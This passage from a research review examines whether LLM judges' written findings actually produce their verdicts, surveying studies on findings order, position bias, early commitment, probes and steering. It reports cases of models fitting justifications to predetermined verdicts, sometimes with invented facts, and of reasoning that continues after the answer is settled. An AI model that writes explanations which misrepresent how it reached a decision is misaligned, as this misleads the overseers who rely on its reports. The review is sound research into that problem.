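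These figures measure disagreement with the dataset, which doesn't always mean that a judge contradicted itself, since it may have misread the evidence as one-sided. Xu therefore asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The wording of the question could have prompted these answers, but when a one-sided verdict had been right, the models reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models' results were unusable because they did too poorly on a check that Xu had set in advance.

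For a stricter test, Xu used the condition in which the judge lists the evidence on both sides before its verdict, and counted how often that list included evidence against the judge's one-sided verdict.

| Model | One-sided verdicts | With opposing evidence on the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 |

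That is 12%, 15%, 18% and 9% of the roughly 150 claims. These may be the closest figures to contradiction rates for a findings-first format, but they are probably too high, since a judge may list an item and then discount it. Still, the median number of opposing items was two, so a single stray entry doesn't explain most of the cases. The selected claims were also hard ones, in which the dataset's annotators had already seen a conflict. These figures don't show that findings-first formats do worse than the verdict-first code reviews, because the tasks, models and counting methods all differ.

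Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges. One-sided verdicts fell from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b, with no clear change for Mistral Small 4. Some of this improvement came from judges answering "conflicting" more readily. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly answered "conflicting" 11 more times on claims whose evidence pointed one way. gpt-oss-120b improved without a similar increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. The judges wrote their reasoning before the verdict in both conditions, so the comparison is between brief and detailed findings and doesn't test whether the order of findings and verdict matters.

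All of these rates depend on the dataset's labels. The reviewers who could not agree on a single conflicting claim were looking at a sample from the same dataset. Xu planned a full human audit but did not complete it.

### Private thinking and the final answer

A reasoning model can also reach one answer in its private thinking and give the user a different one. Outsiders can study this properly only in open models, whose thinking they can read in full.

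In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open models that reason about images. They inserted a false sentence at the start of a model's thinking, such as a claim that a tennis player's black shorts were blue, and let the model continue. They analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. Across 24,451 responses, a program extracted any answer stated in the thinking and compared it with the final answer.

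In 2,914 responses, the model reached the false answer in its thinking, but its final answer was right in 742 of these (25%). In only 22 responses, the model reached the right answer in its thinking and then gave the false one. The two kinds of mismatch together make up about 3% of all responses, though the rate was 12% for the model MiMo-VL-7B and 8% for InternVL3.5-8B. The real rate may be higher, because the program could detect a mismatch only if the thinking contained an explicit answer.

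Nearly all of these mismatches were corrections. In one example, the model ended its thinking with the false answer, then looked at the image again and answered correctly. Forcing the final answer to match the thinking would have made 742 right answers wrong and 22 wrong answers right. That ratio depends on the experiment, though, because the researchers had planted a falsehood in every response. If models make their own mistakes in the final answer as often as in the thinking, the ratio could be very different.

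Two other AI models labelled a sample of 3,000 responses for Lyu and colleagues. More than half of the responses that recovered from the false sentence did so without withdrawing it. Such a response can describe a pair of shorts as blue at the start and black at the end. An auditor reading the thinking would be right to report a contradiction, but the verdict is correct and the error is in the finding, as with the receipt that the model overlooked in the envelope.

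The opposite outcome was also common. On questions about everyday scenes, the models gave the false answer 46% of the time on average. In the labelled sample, responses that gave the false answer almost never mentioned the conflict with the image. A check for contradictions would pass most of these responses, because the false statement and the false answer agree.

### Expected verdicts reached by other reasoning

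Ghafoor and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on 84 false health claims that cite real scientific studies. Experts had already written reviews explaining how each claim misrepresents its study. The models read the full study and then gave a verdict and an explanation. The expected verdict was always "incorrect". GPT-5 gave that verdict 75% of the time, Qwen3-32B 73% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%.

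The models often reached the expected verdict through different reasoning from the experts'. GPT-5 gave the expected verdict with reasoning that matched the expert's on 32% of the claims, Qwen3-32B on 15% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8%. Reasoning that differs from the expert's can still be sound. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected that it generalised too hastily from the study. The model made the same objection and correctly added that the claim left out relevant evidence.

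The researchers therefore split the explanations into separate lines of reasoning and assessed those that didn't match an expert's. They accepted between 80% and 87% of all the lines, either because they matched or because they were sound anyway. Another 6% to 9% had no basis in the study, and the remaining 7% to 12% had a basis but did not fully justify the verdict. This last group comes closest to contradicting the verdict, but its lines still gave the verdict weak support.

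Another test makes the sound explanations less reassuring. When the researchers gave the models only the claim, GPT-5 answered "incorrect" 85% of the time, Qwen3-32B 82% and Claude Opus 4.7 77%, all higher rates than when they had the full study. Every claim was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have had a perfect score. The models may have remembered the claims or distrusted claims of that kind. Either way, a model could reach its verdict without the study and then find good reasons for it in the text.

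Jin and Chen found a similar gap in code review. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its explanation described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and test set, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is easier to describe because a buggy program usually gives the wrong output. In one case, a function for counting the digits in a number had a loop that stopped at the wrong value. The explanation correctly described the count as wrong but attributed the error to missing steps. It supported the correct verdict, but a programmer who followed it would have tried to add code instead of changing the loop's stopping value.

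## Experiments that change whether findings or verdict come first

Jin and Chen's code reviewers always wrote the verdict first, and Xu's fact-checkers always wrote their reasoning first, so neither study can show what difference the order makes. Measuring that difference requires an experiment in which the same model judges the same cases in both orders.

Researchers compared the two orders, often called explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, before language models were commonly used as judges. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* that systems that answered questions about images mostly gave the answer first and justified it afterwards. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, and reasoning before answering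 became common advice for hard problems.

Asking for reasoning before the answer doesn't always improve accuracy. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, gave four models the same multiple-choice questions in both orders. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.1% with its reasoning first and 76.4% with its answer first. On questions about common misconceptions, it scored higher with its answer first, 69.0% against 65.6%. The two orders led to the same answer on 66% to 90% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

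Two of Xie's examples show how each order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria had won a Nobel Prize, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" when it had to answer first. It then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka had won one, and defended its answer by distinguishing a country from its citizens. Asked when to watch out for vampires, it correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore and concluded "at night".

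Xie compared two separate answers to the same question, which doesn't show whether either answer contradicts itself. Researchers have since begun to check whether explanations match verdicts, both when the explanation comes first and when the verdict does. Private reasoning has also become common, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### A direct test of consistency

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judge models assess answers to medical and scientific questions one criterion at a time, such as whether the answer tells the user to go to hospital. The judge wrote a true-or-false verdict before an explanation, after one, or without one.

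The two judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each judged answers from two even smaller models in both subjects, for a total of eight settings. GPT-OSS-120B was the auditor. It received the answer, criterion, explanation and verdict, and assessed whether the explanation supported the verdict.

In seven of the eight settings, verdict-first explanations supported their verdicts more often than findings-first explanations did, the opposite of what someone would hope for when asking a model to state its findings first. If order made no difference and each setting were a separate coin toss, verdict-first explanations would do better in at least seven of the eight about 3.5% of the time. The settings share judges and questions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. The count also doesn't measure how large the difference was.

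The auditor was told to mark an explanation as inconsistent not only if it contradicted the verdict, but also if it failed to justify the verdict or was too vague to support it. A judge that hasn't yet committed to a verdict may well write a vaguer explanation, so vagueness could account for some of the difference.

The wording of the prompts could also account for some of the difference. The findings-first prompt asked for an explanation of "why the response does or does not meet the criteria", while the verdict-first prompt asked for a "brief justification". A justification is meant to support a verdict, so that word could have led a judge to write more supportive text regardless of the order.

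Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each verdict with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Verdict-first was the most accurate of the three formats in five of the eight settings. It made the judges more lenient than findings-first did, so they gave credit more often both to answers that deserved it and to answers that didn't. If a shop's model changed in this way, it would wrongly refuse fewer refunds and wrongly grant more.

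This leniency probably doesn't explain the better consistency. Under the auditor's instructions, an explanation for "true" had to support every part of the criterion, while an explanation for "false" only had to name one part that the answer failed. A more lenient judge would answer "true" more often on criteria that describe something desirable, so its explanations would have to meet the stricter requirement more often.

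Zhang and colleagues also tested how much verdicts changed when they told the judge to be strict or permissive about indirect evidence. In seven of the eight settings, verdicts changed least when the judge gave them before its findings. They count this as a strength, but a judge told to ignore indirect evidence ought to change some of its verdicts. A judge whose verdict stays the same under both instructions may not be applying either.

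### Using the verdicts for training

The researchers then used the judges to train the small models that had written the answers. For each question, a model wrote eight answers and the judge scored them on every criterion. Training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A stronger model graded the trained models on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons of the three formats.

Training with verdict-first judgments gave the best average score in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including two ties. Nearly all of the advantage came from the small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With it, verdict-first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons and beat findings-first by an average of 0.018 on a scale that runs up to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B, verdict-first was best or tied in four of eight, and the average difference was only 0.0005.

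Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using a 7-billion-parameter judge to train a model of the same size. Verdict-first did better on three of the four tests, but it lost more on the fourth than it gained on the other three combined. These results are a reason to try both orders when training with a small judge, but they don't show that verdict-first is generally better.

They also provide little evidence about contradictions. Training used only the verdicts, not the explanations, so a judge that contradicted itself on every criterion could still train a model well if its verdicts were right.

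### One criterion at a time

Zhang and colleagues sent a separate request for each criterion in their main experiments. They also tried sending all the criteria together, which is cheaper and closer to a form with one line per condition. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight settings. The small judge's explanations supported its verdicts much less often, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed.

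The small judge also became more lenient when it had the whole list, especially on criteria near the beginning and in the middle. Repeated runs agreed less often in seven of the eight settings. Training with these judgments gave a higher score than training with separate ones in only six of 16 comparisons.

For the shop, this suggests asking about the purchase date, the seal and the receipt in three separate requests, at least with a small model, so that the answer about the date can't affect the answer about the receipt. The experiment doesn't show that the shop's refund decisions would be more consistent, though, because each criterion had its own verdict and no model had to combine the verdicts into a final decision.

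True-or-false verdicts matched their explanations better than ratings from 0 to 10 did in seven of eight settings, even though the auditor held ratings to a looser standard. The looser standard was needed because an explanation rarely implies exactly a 6 or a 7.

### Misleading explanations and fitted ones

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate explanation can mislead a weak judge, and that writing the verdict first protects it. If the small judge first writes that an answer never mentions a hospital, it will probably mark the criterion as unmet, even if the answer does mention one. GPT-OSS-20B would make fewer such mistakes, which fits its smaller difference in training.

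The training scores allow a rough check of this idea. A judge that writes only a verdict is also protected from its own bad explanations, so it should do about as well as a verdict-first judge. With the small judge, however, verdict-only beat findings-first by an average of 0.008, and verdict-first beat verdict-only by another 0.010. The explanation in a verdict-first answer comes too late to improve the verdict, so the extra 0.010 must come from the wording of the request or from chance. Similarly, Jin and Chen found that asking GPT-4o for an explanation changed the verdicts it wrote before explaining anything.

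Misleading explanations also can't account for findings-first answers being less consistent in seven of the eight settings. If a false explanation leads the model to a verdict that matches it, the auditor finds nothing wrong, so findings-first answers would be less accurate but very consistent.

A better explanation for the consistency result is that models fit an explanation to a verdict they have already written, which reduces contradictions but can make the findings less accurate. Claude's answer about Nigeria looks like an example. Both effects could occur in the same judge, with misleading explanations lowering accuracy when findings come first and fitted explanations raising consistency when the verdict comes first.

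Zhang and colleagues could distinguish these effects better by checking whether the explanations are true. If judges fit explanations to verdicts, wrong verdicts in the verdict-first format should come with false statements that support them. If judges instead explain more clearly once they have decided, verdict-first explanations should be more accurate as well as more consistent.

### A model that can write the verdict at any point

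Some language models, called *masked diffusion models*, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, beginning with the easiest to predict rather than working from left to right. Such a model can write the verdict before the findings, even when the findings come first on the form.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) compared a model of this kind, LLaDA-8B, with two ordinary ones on 500 factual claims. Each model received the relevant evidence and had to decide whether it supported or refuted the claim.

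| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with private thinking | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

These differences are small. Devasier ran each test once, and with 500 claims, chance can easily move a score by two points. A model that always answered "refuted" would also have done about as well as Llama, because the study's separate results for true and false claims imply that about 71% of the claims were false.

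LLaDA filled in its verdict within the first few steps, long before it had finished the justification, whether it was asked for the verdict or the justification first. Asking for the justification first moved the verdict further down the answer without changing when the model settled it.

Devasier then forced a real delay by blocking the verdict until LLaDA had filled in a given share of the text. With no delay, accuracy was 86.2%. A 25% delay made almost no difference, probably because the first words LLaDA fills in are mostly the form's punctuation and labels. Accuracy fell to 79.2% at a 50% delay and to 71.9% at 90%, about what it would be if LLaDA always answered "refuted". LLaDA often had the right verdict early on, then switched to a wrong one as it filled in more of the justification.

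This is the clearest case of written findings making verdicts worse, but the conditions were unusual. LLaDA had only about 48 tokens for its justification, and the block prevented it from working in the order it would otherwise have followed. On a problem that needs several steps of calculation, an early guess would probably be less reliable and delaying the answer more useful.

### Forcing a wrong verdict or a bad justification

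Devasier also used LLaDA to test both effects separately. In one test, he fixed a wrong verdict and let the model fill in the justification. Another model then classified the results. In 56% of cases, LLaDA's justification supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44%, the justification supported the right verdict, contradicting the fixed one.

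Models therefore do fit explanations to verdicts, but not reliably. If LLaDA is typical, checking verdict-first answers for contradictions would catch many wrong verdicts but miss more than half. However, a verdict that a researcher imposes is harder for a model to justify than one it chose itself, since a model is more likely to have reasons for its own mistakes.

In the other test, which reversed the process, Devasier gave LLaDA the justifications it had written around the wrong verdicts, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and had it fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it had justifications written by people. One true claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. LLaDA had written in its justification that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates, and it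 then judged the claim to be false.

So a bad justification can lead a model to the wrong verdict, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of their small judge. With the flawed justifications, LLaDA judged 73.4% of the false claims correctly but only 17.2% of the true ones.

### Accuracy on other tasks

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) also found that masked diffusion models keep their accuracy in either order, but ordinary models lost significant accuracy when they had to answer first, unlike the Llama model in Devasier's test. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which used a puzzle called the car wash problem, a prompt designed to structure the model's reasoning stopped helping when the conclusion came first. Order seems to matter more when a model has to work something out than when it has to compare a claim with evidence it has been given.

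Putting the explanation before the answer can raise one model's score and lower another's on the same task. Liang and colleagues tested two models that read images, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, each with about 7 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Scores were out of 100 and combined missed cases and false alarms. For contradictions, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 with its explanation first and 52.1 with its answer first, while LLaVA scored 62.4 with its explanation first and 75.6 with its answer first.

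Training on examples in both orders nearly removed these gaps. Qwen-VL then scored 87.4 and 88.4 on contradictions, and gave the same answer in both orders 93.5% of the time, up from 58.1%. Developers who can train a model may therefore be able to greatly reduce the effect of order.

Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations reflect a model's reasoning. The LLaDA results give reason to doubt this, because the model was accurate in both orders even though its verdict was settled before most of the justification was written. High agreement can also come from a bias toward one option. When LLaVA had to match a caption to one of two images, it nearly always chose the first. It was right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8% when the second was, yet its answers in the two orders agreed in at least 94% of cases.

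A related group of experiments compares quick verdicts with reasoned ones. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), *SLMJury*, 13 small models judged whether students' answers were right, once in at most ten tokens and once with room for thousands. Eight of the 13 did better with the quick verdict on mathematics, while eight did better with reasoning on general questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

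The judges in that study could see the correct answer, which helps explain the mathematics results. A judge that only has to compare two numbers gains little from writing out its reasoning and has more chances to make a mistake. Checking for a receipt may be a similar task, while deciding whether a crumpled slip counts as a receipt is closer to the general questions.

The most favourable result for answering first comes from code generation. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues trained models on examples with the code before the reasoning instead of after it, and performance improved by a relative 9.86% (for example, from 50% to about 55%). But a model can solve a problem step by step as it writes a program, which it can't do in a one-word verdict.

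### Verdicts from the first token

Developers sometimes take a verdict from a judge model before it has written anything. The software picks whichever permitted verdict has the higher probability as the first token. The same thing happens when a form puts the verdict first and the software blocks every token that isn't a valid verdict. Both methods guarantee a verdict, even if the model would otherwise have started with "Let me compare the two answers".

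Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested how reliable these forced verdicts are. Their judges had to choose the better of two responses and saw each pair in both orders. A reliable judge would pick the same response each time. The analysis focused on 924 pairs for which the judge would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. The judge for these pairs was always a small Qwen3 model with private thinking off.

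On those pairs, swapping the responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time. In all but two of those 829 reversals, the judge had picked whichever response came first. When the researchers let the judge write before giving its verdict, the reversal rate fell to 47.5%. Tossing a coin would produce about the same rate, so writing removed the bias towards the first response, but the result doesn't show that the judge could identify the better one.

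Accuracy hardly changed, differing by less than one percentage point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on the undecided pairs either way. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no problem with forced verdicts, even though a verdict-first form that forces a guess could lead the model to write a plausible explanation for a choice that depended only on position.

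Some judges that did begin with a verdict later contradicted it. They opened with the label for one response, compared the two, and concluded that the other was better. This happened in 5.5% of the checked answers from Qwen3-4B, 5.4% from Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% from Qwen3-8B and none of 300 from Llama 3.1 8B. In these cases, software that reads only the first token would record the rejected verdict.

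How often a judge began with a verdict varied a good deal with small changes. Qwen3-8B began with one in both orders for 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting this rate because it is easy to measure, even without knowing the right answers.

### Removing the explanation

If written findings make a judge's verdicts more stable, the verdicts should change more often without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this on 13 judges by comparing verdicts that followed an explanation with verdicts given alone. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, then saw the same pairs with the order of the answers swapped. Some pairs were easy, with answers from models of very different ability, and others were hard, with both answers from a single model. The table shows how often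 the swap changed the verdict for six of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
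| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |

On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less stable when they gave no explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less stable and six became more stable. The researchers conclude that weaker models need the explanation and some of the best ones don't. Much of the table fits that conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini ranked near the bottom on hard pairs and still improved when it gave no explanation.

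The same study found that writing criteria first helped more reliably. Instability fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote its own criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair. Without fixed criteria, a judge may value brevity in one comparison and detail in the next. The shop's refund policy already provides fixed criteria, so the shop would gain less from this step.

A different test of stability gave nearly the opposite result. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same comparison again. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on the second run, depending on the instructions, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it wrote only a verdict.

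This doesn't mean that the verdict-only judge was more reliable. The share of ties rose from 18.5% with the standard instructions to 43.5% when the judge gave only a verdict. The benchmark combines two verdicts on each prompt, one for each order of the answers, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would produce a tie on every prompt in every rerun. Position bias of the kind Villuri and colleagues found could explain some of the extra ties. The judge could also rate the answers as closer in quality when it doesn't reason.

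Yorke's comparison in the standard setup changed more than the reasoning, because asking for a verdict alone also removed the instructions to write a model answer and look for errors. A second pair of setups avoids part of this problem, because neither asked for a model answer. The result was similar: 19.3% of outcomes changed on a rerun when the verdict came after reasoning, and 2.0% changed without reasoning.

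Repeatability is therefore a poor guide to whether findings help. Reasoning gives a model more chances to diverge from one run to the next, and some of those differences may lead to a better verdict. Zhang and colleagues also found that verdicts without explanations were the most repeatable but not the most accurate overall.

### When the model has already thought privately

The order of findings and verdict in the visible answer should affect accuracy less for a model that reasons privately, because the model can draw on the same private reasoning either way.

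The available results mostly fit this. Qwen3-8B, which thought privately in Devasier's test, was 1.5 points more accurate with its verdict first, a difference of seven or eight claims. Removing the visible explanation made little difference to how Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which also think privately, judged hard pairs. DeepSeek-R1 became less stable on easy pairs, however, so the visible explanation may have helped there. More private reasoning also seemed to help, since GPT-OSS-120B became more stable as the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

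Laddha and colleagues couldn't get quick verdicts from the models that always think, because those models used up the ten tokens on thinking. With such models, a developer can choose only the order of the visible text.

The effect of private thinking on contradictions is less clear, because none of these experiments varied both the order and the amount of private thinking and then checked the explanations against the verdicts. If a model decides on a refund before it starts its visible answer, it could fit the findings to that decision even when it writes them first. The consistency advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for verdict-first answers would then shrink, because the model would be writing its explanation after the decision in both formats.

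The order may still matter for practical reasons. Liang and colleagues found that answers with the explanation first were harder for software to read, because the models more often failed to follow the required format. Qwen-VL sometimes rejected all the options or wrote a new caption instead of choosing one. Training largely removed these errors.

A better experiment would use requests like the shop's, with one line for each condition and a rule that determines the verdict. Each model would write the same lines in both orders, with identical wording and with private thinking on and off. A program could then count the contradictions without an auditor, and the researchers could check each finding against the facts. That would show whether an order reduces contradictions by improving the verdicts or by making the findings agree with bad verdicts.

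## Whether the written findings produce the verdict

Suppose a findings-first model answers yes on the date, the seal and the receipt, and then writes "refund due". The findings may agree with the verdict because the model checked each condition and applied the policy, or because it settled on a refund as soon as it read the request and then filled in the findings to match. The second case is an example of *early commitment*, in which a model settles internally on an answer before its written reasoning reaches one, as LLaDA did with its early verdicts.

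Checking for contradictions can't show whether the findings came before the verdict or were written to fit it, just as it can't reveal coherence-based reasoning in people.

### Reading an answer and changing it

For every token, each layer of a language model reads a list of numbers, called *activations*, and adds to them. After the last layer, the model turns the activations into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can try to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning starts. They can also alter the activations or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

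Being able to read information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked the small model Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced "Texas" with "California" in the activations at the word "Dallas", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such swaps could redirect the answer to questions of this kind 92% to 98% of the time. The state was also readable in the activations just before the model answered, but the model didn't use it there.

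In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 judge models. Edits typically began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict only became readable about 91% of the way through. Both depths are within the calculation of a single token, so they don't show whether a judge settles its verdict before it writes any reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram also warn that even a successful edit doesn't prove that the judge relies on the edited information when it runs normally.

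### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for early commitment to an answer in five models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a description of how things are ordered, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning and answer.

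The researchers built a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the answer from activations, for each model and task. They recorded the activations at the final colon of the prompt for 500 training questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between the activations and *w*. A high score predicts "yes".

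The table gives the range across the five models. The last column is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social acceptability | −1 to +3 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | +7 to +11 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
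| Ordering | 0 to +24 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The researchers report the best layer for each probe, apparently chosen using the test questions, which slightly inflates the scores. But the probes did more than detect the right answer. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, and its probe still scored 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of the model's mistakes. Prediction was worst on the ordering puzzles, where some models gained most from writing out their reasoning.

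Some decisions are also predictable in models that reason privately. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two such models would call an outside tool, such as a search function, or reply directly. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, the decision may have changed during the reasoning.

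In the closest experiment on judge models, *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judges wrote brief reasoning and then chose the better of two responses. Swapping the order of the responses changed between 32% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. A probe trained on the judges' activations partly predicted which verdicts would change (AUC 0.62 to 0.85). But it read the activations after the judge had written its reasons, so the results can't show whether the order of the responses shaped the reasons, which then shaped the verdict, or whether the judge had chosen before writing them.

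### Pushing the model towards another answer

To test whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model wrote. This technique is called *steering*. They took questions the model had answered correctly and steered towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also steered in random directions by the same amount.

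Steering along *w* changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. The share of answers changed by random pushes levelled off at about half, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question, so a hard enough push in any direction seems to break the model's reasoning.

The reasoning often changed along with the answer. One model had correctly called a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the statement plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. A model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

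In a random sample of 200 altered responses, GPT-5-mini judged that the conclusion did not follow from the stated reasons in 148. In the other 52 it did follow, nearly always from a false premise. An auditor looking for contradictions would therefore have caught about three-quarters of these forced errors, compared with 44% when Devasier forced LLaDA to give a wrong verdict. Strong steering also makes models write nonsense (one response called a wish to be disabled a "choyevness"), so the three-quarters figure is probably too high for errors that models make on their own.

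A bigger problem with treating this as proof of early commitment is that Cox and colleagues kept pushing the model at every token, including the answer itself. In the limes example, the model could have reasoned normally, with the push changing only the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops the push before the answer. The false claim about Messi is harder to explain that way, because the push had already changed the reasoning.

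Results for reasoning models are mixed. On GPT-OSS-20B, steering had barely more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering decisions about tools. Their strongest pushes changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. This experiment also continued the push while the model wrote, so the same doubt applies.

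### Removing or rewriting the reasoning

Altering the written reasoning avoids that problem, because it changes the activations only through the text the model reads. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each of 20 combinations of model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on sports questions, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers. So most of these answers didn't need the reasoning that came before them.

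In another version, GPT-5 edited the reasoning just enough to imply the opposite answer, for example by adding a "not", without stating that answer. These edits changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms, 10% to 38% of those about social acceptability, and 16% to 54% on the other two tasks.

The probes had predicted the anachronism answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach them. Yet the models usually changed their answers when the reasoning pointed the other way. An early answer seems more like a strong first impression than a final decision. A false finding could therefore overturn a correct first impression, which is close to what the court in *Spock* feared.

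When editing the reasoning did not change the model's answer, the answer contradicted that reasoning but was correct. This happened at least 62% of the time on social questions. Forcing these answers to match the reasoning would have made them wrong. The same is true of most of the mismatches that Lyu and colleagues found.

### When the answer forms

The tests so far compare the start of the reasoning with the end. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed nine open models through each step of their reasoning on seven sets of problems. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final calculation to the activations of an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that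 answer yet.

The internal answer and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a test of broad knowledge. Of the mismatches the researchers' detectors flagged, 58.0% came after the internal answer had stabilised, when the text still read as if the answer were undecided.

Much of that later text made no difference to the answer. Replacing it changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning short at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because a random cut will often come before the model has an answer.

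The 58.0% is a share of flagged mismatches, not of all reasoning, and one step could trigger several detectors. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it won't detect when a model settles early on a wrong refund and then invents a receipt, which is the case a developer would most want to find. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest ones.

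Reasoning can be useful on a task even when a model commits to its answer early. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 98.3% of the planning problems right, although its text and its internal answer agreed on only a third of the steps. Across five models, reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where this agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42). The planning task accounts for much of that pattern, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

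### When the findings already contain a conclusion

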